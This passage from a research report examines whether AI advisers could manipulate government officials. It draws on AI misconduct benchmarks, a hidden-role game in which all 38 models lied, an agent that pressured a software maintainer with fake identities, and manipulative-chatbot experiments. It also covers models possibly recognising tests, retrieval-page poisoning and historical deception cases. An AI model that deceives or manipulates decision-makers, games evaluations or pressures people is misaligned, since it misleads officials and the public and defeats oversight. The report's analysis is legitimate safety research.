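| Qwen | Qwen3-235B: 72.7%; Qwen3.5-35B: 35.7%; Qwen3.5-397B: 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B: 58.7%; 120B: 46.8% |
| Kimi | K2-Thinking: 46.8%; K2.5: 32.3% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 55.3% |
| MiniMax | M2.5: 24.1% |

These percentages do not predict how often a ministry's AI adviser would manipulate anyone. Kimi-K2-Thinking, an AI model that was also among those tested, wrote the situations to tempt other models. Many are games in which bluffing is a natural move, and the games produced the highest average rate, at 57 per cent. A single AI judge scored every answer. Two human experts rated 70 of the situations 2.34 out of 3 for how well they created a real opportunity for misconduct, while a panel of AI models gave the full set 2.92. The downloaded models also lacked the filters and monitoring that companies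 usually add to a finished product.

Newer and larger models did much better than others in the same family, possibly because their developers had trained them better. Kumarage and colleagues also consider the possibility that newer models behave well because they are better at recognising a test. The lowest average rate, 29 per cent, came from situations designed to probe whether a model notices that it is being evaluated. This is consistent with the second explanation but does not prove it.

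The test also covers only AI safety limits, so it is most relevant to the officials who decide how much freedom AI systems should have. Some of them already use such systems to prepare for those decisions.

There is clearer evidence that models can lie to win a political contest. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models the transcript of a party game and the role of a hidden faction leader whom the other players had just challenged to reveal its loyalty. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them and the winner could pardon the offence. All 38 models lied at least once. Six models also lied in a version about snails and slugs, so the political labels were not the cause. Each model had only 2 to 30 attempts, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. They had also assigned the role and made lying the way to win. The result shows that models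 from every major family could produce a strategic lie, but it is not evidence that any of them would do so unprompted in an ordinary briefing.

### A software maintainer and the missing political case

The closest case to an AI pressuring a real decision-maker comes from software development. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, a person who decides which changes go into a shared program. The milling company also uses fake identities when it writes to the ministry as worried parents and bakers, but a person directs the company, whereas an agent may produce such tactics in the course of a task. However, the maintainer refused, and their authority covered only a piece of software.

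No one has shown a model pursuing a political aim of its own against an official. This is the strongest objection to the scenario, and it has more force now than a few years ago because millions of people question these systems about politics every day and researchers look for this behaviour. They found sycophancy, however, as soon as they measured it, so a ministry with limited time would have good reason to deal with sycophancy first.

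One serious reply is that officials' conversations with AI systems are mostly secret, so a case inside a government could easily go unnoticed, although the secrecy is not evidence that one has occurred. Another is that trust and access are still growing. In the scenario, the system lies only after a year of good forecasts and after the staff have put it in charge of the minister's mail. Few officials have yet given an AI adviser that position, but governments are moving in that direction. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and that the department would make "all appropriate data" from military systems available to AI. Wider access makes a model's hidden aim more dangerous if it has one, but no more likely to exist, and the evidence on whether models have such aims still comes almost entirely from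 situations that researchers designed.

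## How far does manipulated advice change decisions?

Manipulated advice matters only if it changes what an official does, which is hard to test because ministers rarely volunteer for experiments and it would be irresponsible to put a false estimate in a real brief. There seems to be no published experiment that gave manipulated AI advice to sitting ministers, legislators or diplomats. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models as advisers on real bills from Romania's parliament, but no legislator took part, so it can't show whether the advice would have changed a vote.

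The available evidence comes from people who resemble officials in some way. A few studies recruited civil servants or future army officers. Others asked members of the public to act as officials, and most measured only whether a chatbot changed someone's opinion.

### Civil servants and officer cadets

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) is one of the oldest studies and has the most realistic participants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that cast doubt on it. The civil servants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias.

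In an earlier round, 904 members of the public followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants did not show it, possibly because the Dutch government had just been through a scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits.

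This is mildly reassuring about officials, but the experiment measured automation bias by comparison with a human expert, so it would find none if bad predictions from either source misled people equally often.

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured the effect of wrong advice on military judgement more directly, by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in 2024. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide, from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually saw a suggestion, sometimes wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Overreliance was highest among people who knew a little about AI, much as beginners in many subjects overestimate what they know.

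In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with about 18 per cent for the public group. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and familiarity with AI.

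Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. The cadets' approach is sensible as long as the description is true. If someone tampered with a system after it had passed its tests, it might most mislead the users who took test results seriously.

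Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they treat as a sign of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when it is right. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the analysis appears to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI and there was nothing to reject. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and about 45 per cent of rounds involved AI, which gives a total of roughly 1,580, close to the 1,592 rounds analysed.

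West Point's training, which covers AI, may explain the gap between cadets and the public, but people who choose a military academy may already differ from other students. The public also took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. A minister is in a worse position than either group because she has no guide to check a cost estimate against.

### A city budget and a chatbot with a political lean

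In the experiment closest to a policy decision, members of the public played the mayor of a city. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to divide leftover city money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each participant sent a first plan to a chatbot for comment, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final plan. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

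People moved money in the direction the chatbot favoured, even against their own party's usual priorities. With 100 million to spend, the average Democrat who talked to the conservative version would have cut education by 5.7 million and welfare by 2.7 million, and given veterans 5.5 million more and public safety 3 million more. The average Republican who talked to the liberal version would have cut public safety by 6.6 million and given education 5 million more.

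About 54 per cent of those who had a biased chatbot noticed the bias, but their budgets shifted about as much as those of people who didn't notice. That is worrying for a ministry that relies on staff to spot a slanted brief. However, only about 100 people noticed the bias, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may have been too small to detect a modest protective effect from noticing it. The budgets of people who said they knew more than average about AI shifted somewhat less, though this result was also weak.

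The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative version focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one focused on fairness and vulnerable residents. Someone checking these conversations for pushy language or false statements could easily have missed the bias.

In a second task, the same people asked the chatbot about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. About four in five began by asking what the subject was, as a minister might with an unfamiliar policy. The biased versions often changed their opinions too. But on subjects that liberals tend to support, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved members of both parties to the left. Since a chatbot without hidden instructions can still influence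 people, comparing the biased versions with the neutral one may understate the total effect of talking to a chatbot.

A real mayor would probably have moved less money. The participants had no campaign promises, budget office or voters, and many may have had no firm view about veterans' services until they had to enter a number. The task also had no correct budget, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can shift priorities but provides little evidence on whether it can make someone believe a false cost figure.

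### Chatbots told to steer people towards a bad choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical purchases or personal conflicts to consider, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A third of the chatbots were designed to help, a third had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the rest had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

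In the purchasing decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 60 per cent of the time with either manipulative chatbot. The paper gives two figures for the helpful chatbot, 28.3 per cent in its results and 35.8 per cent in its summary, but the gap is large either way. In the personal conflicts, the rates were about 42 per cent with the manipulative chatbots and 13 per cent with the helpful one. The list of tactics made almost no difference, which suggests that anyone who can write a hidden instruction could produce the effect without knowing any psychology.

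The manipulative chatbots did harm partly by not helping people choose well. In the purchasing decisions, the helpful chatbot moved people to the best option in 32 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for the manipulative ones. Most people still found the manipulative chatbots useful, and only 13 per cent of those who used the simpler version for purchases mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Nobody asked them directly, so more may have been suspicious. Participants also had nothing to lose, because the purchases were imaginary.

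The effect of manipulation seems to vary with the subject. Akbulut and colleagues found that explicit instructions to manipulate multiplied participants' odds of reversing a belief by 2.1 in discussions of public policy, 3.4 in finance and 1.4 in health. If 20 people in 100 would have changed sides on a policy anyway, an odds ratio of 2.1 would raise that to about 34. Finance may be the better guide to the grain brief, since both involve uncertain figures that most people can't check.

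### Flattery and ordinary advice

Chatbots that were not told to manipulate people have had much weaker effects. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning, then measured the gap between the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no advice, whereas flattery would have widened it if it had hardened opinions. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen.

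The likely reason is that the chatbot was informative as well as flattering. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used it were slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann also made a far more sycophantic version, which lost most of this benefit. Its users ended up about as far apart as people who had received no advice.

This is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't always make people more extreme, but it doesn't apply to an adviser that pushes everyone in the same direction. Suppose one minister thinks the grain restriction will cost 4 billion and another thinks 16 billion. If a slanted brief lowers both figures by 2 billion, the gap between them is still 12 billion, and a study that measured only that gap would find no effect.

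Flattery may also do little to change the views of people who are already sure. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans estimated the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI recommendation and then revised their estimate. They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident view, and hardly at all when it agreed with one. If this carries over to policy, an AI that flattered a confident minister would mostly leave her mistakes in place, while one that contradicted her would have more influence on her decisions, for better or worse.

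The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues measured action separately from trust. Most of its 572 participants decided in advance how much of a possible £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity, while the rest served as human advisers. Those who talked to ChatGPT-5.5 pledged £25.80 on average, those who talked to another person pledged £28.30, and those who received no advice pledged £30.40. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the evidence that AI advice had no effect is also weak, since the data fit that conclusion only about 2.4 times better than the alternative.

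The AI advisers did not try very hard to change people's minds. When they suggested an amount, it averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. When the model was asked the question directly, outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it evidently adapted to what people wanted to give. The experiment therefore shows that people can trust an adviser without changing their decisions, but it did not test an adviser with an agenda.

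### AI against champion debaters

Studies of political persuasion resemble an official's decision least, but they include the largest experiments and compare AI with the most skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader. The comparison group talked to ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

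| Persuader | Shift compared with the unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI, in the same study as the uncoached debaters | About 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000. Before the second attempt, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their average was slightly higher after the extra coaching, but the difference was not statistically significant.

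The AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it tied with the coached group. Over a conversation of about six exchanges, the limited AI wrote about 330 words and the unlimited AI about 1,900. A two-page brief has perhaps 900 words, enough for many more claims than a debater could type in one conversation, and there is no length limit when a minister chats with the AI directly.

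Back-and-forth conversation may matter less than one would expect. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, describes a study in which conversations and highly customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument. The two findings are compatible if people respond mainly to information, which a written argument can also contain. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, the older models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had smaller effects, with messages that moved people by 2 to 4 points, about as much as messages by ordinary people. Some of the difference from the 2026 figures must come from the format and the choice of issues, so the models may have improved less than a direct comparison would indicate.

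Labeling advice as AI-generated probably wouldn't make it much less persuasive. In an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, written policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*.

Persuasion like this need not be manipulation, but the same ability would serve a dishonest adviser.

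### When does a changed belief become a changed decision?

Decisions usually have consequences, unlike ratings on a 0-to-100 scale. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also had AI compete with canvassers from a British fundraising firm for real donations to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. Maier and colleagues found no effect on donations. The obvious difference is that their AI was advising people, while Hackenburg's was trying to raise money.

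In most of the experiments, AI systems instructed to push people in a particular direction usually succeeded, while systems without such an instruction had small or inconsistent effects.

| Experiment | The AI's instructions | What people could change | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Favour liberal or conservative priorities | A city budget | None |
| Sabour and colleagues | Promote a harmful option | A purchase or a response to a conflict | None |
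| Hackenburg and colleagues | Change an opinion, or raise money | An opinion, or a donation | None for opinions; real money for donations |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Discuss the decision, with extra flattery in one version | 30 kinds of choice | Choices affected payment |
| Maier and colleagues | Advise on a donation | A donation | A share of £97, if they won |

Officials often face yes-or-no choices, so a change in belief may not change the decision. In the photograph experiment, AI recommendations moved people's estimates by 7 percentage points on average. Suppose the grain minister restricts exports whenever she thinks a restriction is more likely than not to be affordable. An upward push of 7 points changes her decision only if she starts between 43 and 50 per cent. If a government faced 400 such decisions, with starting beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the push would reverse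 28 of them.

Advice can also affect a decision by changing how sure someone feels. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were slightly more confident in their choices after talking to the ordinary chatbot, including in tasks with no right answer. The added confidence was reasonable where the advice had made them more accurate. But a minister who gained the same confidence from a slanted brief might not call the trade official who would have questioned the figure.

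### Why a minister might be harder to mislead

Nearly all the participants in these experiments decided alone, but the grain minister has staff who read the brief before she does and a finance minister who may bring a competing estimate. A second source can considerably weaken the effect of slanted advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a city manager making forecasts. When they received advice from both an official AI system and a personal one, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess and the rest to the two systems.

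Suppose the minister's own guess is 10 billion, a tilted brief gives 4 billion and an honest second opinion gives 10 billion. If she weighted all three equally, her estimate would be 8 billion. If the second opinion were also tilted to 4 billion, her estimate would be 6 billion.

An adviser who expects a leader to seek a second opinion can exaggerate to offset it, and Liu and Sinchaisri calculated by how much. Suppose an adviser wants a minister to settle on 8 billion, and her own guess is 10 billion. If she never consults another source and gives the adviser's figure the same weight as her own, the adviser should claim 6 billion. If she always consults an honest chatbot that will say 10 billion, the adviser should claim 4 billion. If she consults the chatbot half the time, the adviser's best claim is about 5.4 billion, which leads her to 7.7 billion when she doesn't consult it and 8.5 billion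 when she does. Second opinions therefore make manipulation less accurate when the adviser can't predict whether she will seek one, although the adviser can fully offset one that is certain.

Expertise also offers limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Ministers who know a great deal about politics may still know very little about a subject such as grain.

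Many ministers also hold strong views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that chatbots persuade moderates more easily and may entrench people with extreme views by disagreeing with them. This seems to contradict the photograph experiment, in which confident people changed their estimates most when the AI disagreed. The difference may be that estimating a stranger's age doesn't involve political identity. A minister who has campaigned for the restriction might reject any argument against it but still accept a false figure for next year's harvest.

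Accountability probably helps too, since a minister who has to defend the cost in parliament has a reason to check it. But she may also accept a figure because it comes with sources she can blame later. No one in these experiments had to answer publicly for a choice, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

### Why a minister might be easier to mislead

Time pressure could weaken all of these protections. Staff who would normally call an outside expert may not have time to do so before a decision is due, and a rival estimate is useless if it arrives afterward. The aircraft experiment gave people only seconds, but the rounds with less time were also harder in other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

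A leader who consults a chatbot privately does so without staff or rivals involved, and may also find an unwelcome argument easier to accept. Stanford University (2025) describes experiments in which people read the same text arguing against their own position on a policy, and were more receptive if they believed AI, rather than a person, had written it. A minister who would dismiss an argument from the finance ministry as departmental rivalry might therefore listen to it from a chatbot. This receptiveness would help if the argument were sound, but someone who had tampered with the chatbot could equally exploit it.

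Repeated use is the hardest condition to reproduce, because most experiments last less than an hour. A 2016 review of automation bias by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good record evidently makes people check less. But people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment who already used AI every week were not more vulnerable to flattery, and the advice drew their choices closer together than it did other people's. Regular users may learn to discount praise without learning to catch a rare wrong figure, which is usually harder to notice. No experiment seems to have given a decision-maker a year of good advice followed by one false claim, which is how the adviser in the audit-unit scenario succeeds.

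## What does history show about rulers misled or displaced by advisers?

Historians have recorded many cases of leaders who depended on the same adviser for years, which an hour-long experiment can't reproduce. Some of these leaders were replaced by their advisers, and others received intelligence reports written by their enemies. This evidence is harder to interpret than an experiment, because nobody can repeat the events with a different adviser and compare the results.

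### Two early threat models

Writers on government have long described ways to manipulate the advice rulers receive. *Han Feizi*, a Chinese handbook for rulers from the third century BC, is named after the philosopher Han Fei. Its chapter "The Eight Villainies" lists eight strategies that ministers use against a ruler and gives a remedy for each.

| Route | What the ministers do | What the ruler should do |
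|---|---|---|
| Bedfellows | Bribe his lovers to ask for favours when he is relaxed | Enjoy their company but refuse their requests |
| Attendants | Bribe favourites who guess his wishes and agree in unison | Hold them responsible for what they say |
| Elders and kin | Win over princes and senior statesmen, whose joint proposals he accepts | Listen, then reward or punish them afterwards |
| Harmful pleasures | Tax the people to build him palaces, and take a share | Accept only what he has ordered himself |
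| The people | Hand out money until everyone praises the ministers | Give all relief on his own orders |
| Fluent speakers | Hire orators to tempt and frighten him | Find out the real abilities and faults of the people they praise or attack |
| Armed force | Keep private soldiers to intimidate officials and commoners, whose opinions he follows | Forbid private soldiers |
| Foreign states | Use powerful neighbours to alarm him | Grant lawful foreign requests and refuse the rest |

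In most of these strategies the minister works through other people, so a ruler who examined only his ministers' own advice would miss them. The attendants closely resemble sycophantic AI. They watch the ruler's face, work out what he wants before he knows it himself, and all give the same answer, which he could easily mistake for independent agreement. The handouts resemble the milling company's fake letters to the grain minister, since both create public opinion for a leader to follow.

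The chapter also describes a "lost" ruler, who keeps the throne although the state is no longer in any sense his own.

These warnings did not protect Han Fei or the rulers of Qin. Han Fei died in prison there after a minister turned the king against him. That king, who admired Han Fei's work, later unified China as the First Emperor. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, a palace official named Zhao Gao persuaded the next emperor to stay out of sight and leave government business to him. Zhao Gao then brought a deer to court and called it a horse to see which officials would contradict him.

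In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Machiavelli worries about flattery, but he argues that a prince who lets everyone tell him the truth loses their respect. The prince should instead choose a few wise advisers and let them speak freely, but only on subjects he raises. He should ask them about everything, decide for himself and show anger when he learns that somebody has hidden the truth.

Machiavelli writes in his chapter on ministers that a prince cannot trust a minister who thinks more of his own interests than the prince's, and he claims this test never fails. It would catch a bribed official but not a loyal one who was wrong. He also advises the prince to keep a good minister honest by giving him enough honours and money that he fears any change. If the prince follows Machiavelli's advice to listen to only a few people, an attacker knows whom to approach.

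Machiavelli's most pessimistic claim is that good advice cannot rescue a foolish prince. If the prince had several advisers, each would pursue their own interests, and he could not reconcile their advice. A single very prudent adviser might govern well on his behalf, but would soon take the state from him.

### The Merovingian kings and their mayors

The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, lost their throne to their mayors of the palace. The mayor ran the royal household, which gave him control over the king's estates, appointments and visitors. After King Dagobert I died in 639, several kings inherited as children, and mayors governed for them. A mayor named Grimoald tried to take the throne for his family too soon. In the usual account, he made his own son king in the 650s, and rival Franks executed Grimoald.

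His relatives were more patient. They kept the office in the family, led armies and gave land to their supporters. One of them, Charles Martel, ruled without a king from 737 until he died in 741. His sons installed another Merovingian, Childeric III, in 743. Pippin, one of the sons, asked the pope whether the Franks should have kings without power. In 751 he sent Childeric to a monastery and became king himself.

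Einhard, a courtier of Charlemagne, described the last Merovingian kings as long-haired figureheads who gave ambassadors answers that others had taught them. His account favours the family of Charlemagne, whose father, Pippin, had taken the throne from the Merovingians. Surviving court records show that Childebert III, who died in 711, still decided land disputes against the family of the mayor of the palace, his chief official, so the kings probably kept real power for longer than Einhard suggests.

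Deception played little part in Childeric's fall, because everyone at court knew who governed. An honest adviser could not have saved him, since he had no army or land of his own.

### How Wilhelm II removed Bismarck

When the 29-year-old Wilhelm II became German emperor and king of Prussia in 1888, Otto von Bismarck had led Prussia's government almost continuously since 1862 and Germany's since 1871. The two disagreed about how to treat workers and socialists, and in the weeks before Bismarck resigned in 1890 they also fought over ministers' access to Wilhelm. An order from 1852 required Prussian ministers to consult the head of the government before they reported to the king. Bismarck invoked it to stop his colleagues briefing Wilhelm without him, and Wilhelm told him to revoke it. Wilhelm also accused him of withholding a German consul's reports on Russian troop movements. Bismarck resigned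 on 18 March, and Wilhelm accepted two days later.

Wilhelm could dismiss Bismarck because the constitution gave him that power and the army was loyal to him. He also had generals, relatives and a former tutor who were willing to tell him that Bismarck was wrong. The consul's reports probably made no difference, since Wilhelm and Bismarck had already fallen out.

Wilhelm's decisions did not improve after he took power back. Within months his new government let a secret treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 Russia had allied with France, though historians disagree about how much the lapse contributed to that alliance. A leader who removes a dominant adviser also loses that adviser's knowledge.

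### False sources before the Normandy landings

Before the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, they tried to convince German commanders that the main attack would come near Calais. The British security service MI5 controlled nearly every German spy in Britain. The most famous was Juan Pujol García, codenamed Garbo, who sent the Germans reports from more than twenty agents he had invented. The Allies also broadcast fake radio traffic and built dummy landing craft to suggest that a large army was waiting in south-east England.

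A careful German analyst could have compared the spies' reports with the radio intercepts and found that they matched, but this was no evidence that they were true, because the same people had produced both. Allied fighters also kept most German aircraft from photographing anything that would contradict the story. The Allies could read many coded German messages, so they knew which lies the Germans believed and could adjust the next ones. Someone who planted pages for an AI system to retrieve could similarly test them by asking a public chatbot the ministry's likely questions, then rewrite the pages until the answer changed.

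Three days after the landings, Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion, and the Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. They never discovered that he was deceiving them, and they awarded him the Iron Cross. The deception probably saved many Allied lives, but nobody can say that the landings would have failed without it. Calais was the shortest crossing, so German commanders already expected an attack there, and Allied bombing of railways and bridges would have slowed their reinforcements anyway.

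### The CIA's tainted Soviet reports

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. Because he had betrayed the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union, the KGB, the Soviet security service, could send Washington selected material through agents it controlled.

The CIA then made the problem worse by failing to warn readers about some highly sensitive reports whose sources it knew or suspected were controlled by the KGB. Its director disclosed this in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (Deutch, 1995). The CIA's inspector general recommended holding 12 officers responsible. According to The Independent, some of the tainted information was in top-secret "blue border" reports that couriers hand-delivered to a president.

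CIA rules allowed officers to pass on a double agent's information if they clearly labelled it. The Los Angeles Times article *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995) reports that officers sent out 35 reports from known double agents without a proper warning, and another 60 from agents they merely distrusted. Three of the 95 reached the president. An article from a month earlier, *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* (1995), quotes a higher figure from Arlen Specter, chair of the Senate intelligence committee, who said that presidents received 11. Specter also said that one officer had left out the warning 27 times. One person could thus remove a sign of doubt that every later reader needed, much as the staff member in the grain example could cut "Between 7 and 15 billion" to a single number.

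Officials disagreed about the effect of the reports. Specter first claimed that they had led the United States to waste billions of dollars on weapons, but he became more guarded within days. His counterpart in the House of Representatives, Larry Combest, saw no evidence that any single policy or purchase resulted from the reports. He argued that the information was genuine and that the KGB had supplied it to make its agents look credible. Deutch called the effect on weapons programmes negligible in some cases and measurable "only on the margin" in others. His investigators found no major case in which the Soviets had manoeuvred arms-control negotiators into giving up a military capability.

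These findings are reassuring but incomplete. Specter and the committee's vice chair, Bob Kerrey, objected that the CIA had not fully reviewed all the reports and that the State Department had not taken part in its survey of readers. Still, one false report is unlikely to decide a weapons programme, because such programmes take years and draw on many sources. A false brief could more easily sway the grain minister, who must decide by Friday and has no other brief to rely on.

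The officers' motives are also uncertain. Some reportedly believed that they could separate the true material from the false, and the Pentagon kept asking for more. A Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*, suggested a less innocent reason: if the reports had stopped, the president would have asked why and learned that the CIA had lost its agents. The article conceded that there was no proof that would stand up in court.

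### Stalin before June 1941

Joseph Stalin had better sources than most leaders. In the months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, his spies in Berlin and Tokyo warned of an attack, and so did the British. He read and interpreted many of these reports himself.

Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, knew that Stalin did not expect war in 1941. Stalin's police had already shot several of Golikov's predecessors. In March, Golikov sent Stalin a report that included an outline close to Germany's real invasion plan, but concluded that such rumours were probably disinformation from British or even German intelligence. When a source inside the German air ministry warned in June that an attack was imminent, Stalin wrote an obscene note on the report and called the man a "disinformer".

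Stalin had some reason to doubt the warnings of a German attack in 1941. Germany was still fighting Britain, and Britain would have gained from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Germany also spread stories that its troops in the east were there to deceive the British, or that it would make demands before it attacked. The lies worked because they supported what Stalin already believed, and because his officials were too frightened to argue.

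Honest advice would not have prevented the invasion, but it could have reduced the damage. According to Soviet accounts, the air force lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground. An earlier alert might have saved many of those.

### Curveball and Iraq's weapons

"Curveball" was the codename of an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans questioned him but would not let the CIA do so. US military intelligence nevertheless distributed almost 100 reports based on his claims. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim about the laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003, six weeks before the United States invaded Iraq.

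One of the other sources Powell cited was an Iraqi defector. US military intelligence had already warned that this man was a fabricator, but the people preparing the speech missed the warning. The CIA did not interview Curveball until March 2004, and withdrew his reports soon afterwards. In 2011 Curveball told the Guardian newspaper that he had lied.

A commission appointed by President George W. Bush reported in 2005 that it had found no case of officials pressuring analysts to change their conclusions about Iraq's weapons, but that the analysts worked in an environment that discouraged scepticism. After the invasion, CIA analysts who called for a reassessment had to leave their unit. Nobody had to threaten analysts into concluding that Iraq had the weapons, as Stalin threatened Golikov, because they already assumed it did and required less proof for a story that fitted this assumption.

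The invasion would probably have gone ahead without Curveball. The administration also accused Iraq of having chemical and nuclear programmes, and Bush later said he would have made the same decision even knowing what he had since learned. But Curveball was the main source for the claim about biological weapons, so without him the public case for war would have been weaker.

### Günter Guillaume in Willy Brandt's office

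East Germany's secret service sent Günter Guillaume to West Germany in 1956, and he rose through the Social Democratic Party. He joined Chancellor Willy Brandt's office in 1970 and became one of Brandt's personal aides in 1972. Security officials began to suspect him in 1973 but left him in place while they gathered evidence. That summer he went on holiday to Norway with Brandt and handled secret messages there. Police arrested him in April 1974, and Brandt resigned two weeks later.

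Guillaume had the sort of access an attacker would want, but there is little sign that he changed Brandt's policies. He dealt mainly with party business, and Brandt's ministers and foreign policy advisers had far more influence. East Germany also had little reason to steer Brandt, because it already benefited from his policy of improving relations with the communist states. According to its former spy chief, Markus Wolf, East Germany did intervene in a 1972 confidence vote, which Brandt survived by two votes, but it did so by paying an opposition member of parliament 50,000 marks to help him.

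Guillaume's exposure changed West German politics more than any advice he is known to have given. Brandt might have stayed in office longer without the scandal, although strikes, the oil crisis and rumours about his private life had already weakened him. Wolf later called the affair a serious mistake, since East Germany had helped bring down a chancellor it preferred.

### Access, discovery and effect

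| Case | Who controlled access | Other sources | Time to discovery | Different outcome without deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merovingian kings | The mayor of the palace | Yes, but many nobles depended on the mayor | The mayors governed openly | Probably not |
| Bismarck | Bismarck, in part | Yes, and Wilhelm used them | Under two years of Wilhelm's reign | Probably not |
| Normandy | German intelligence, but the Allies controlled its spies | Few that the Allies could not influence | Not during the war; a full public account in 1972 | Possibly |
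| Tainted CIA reports | CIA reports officers | Yes, many | Up to nine years | Probably only slightly |
| Stalin | Stalin | Yes, and he rejected them | Hours after the attack | Yes, smaller early losses |
| Curveball | German intelligence | Few, and one was a known fabricator | About four years | Probably not on the invasion itself |
| Guillaume | Brandt's office | Yes, many | About four years after he joined it | Not on policy, as far as anyone knows |

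In these cases, other sources helped only when they were independent and the ruler was willing to listen. Stalin had excellent sources but refused to believe them. German commanders in 1944 had several, but all of them came from the enemy. Wilhelm's other advisers made a difference because the emperor wanted to hear them and they did not depend on Bismarck.

The longest deceptions also tended to involve facts that were hard to check. The invasion proved Golikov wrong about three months after his report, but a false account of a secret laboratory can go undetected for years.

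### How often do insiders remove rulers?

A few examples can't show how common these outcomes are. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* includes data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means outside their country's constitutional rules. Of the 303 whose cause of removal was clear, regime insiders removed 205, or about 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy led 30 to step down, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

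Svolik's 68 per cent leaves out dictators who died naturally or left under the rules. About a third of dictators left in those ways, so insiders removed a little under half of the total. Svolik counts soldiers and police as insiders, along with members of the government and the leader's inner circle, and many of them used force and had never controlled what the leader read. The figures support Han Fei's general warning that a ruler should fear the people closest to him, but they don't show how often those people used distorted advice.

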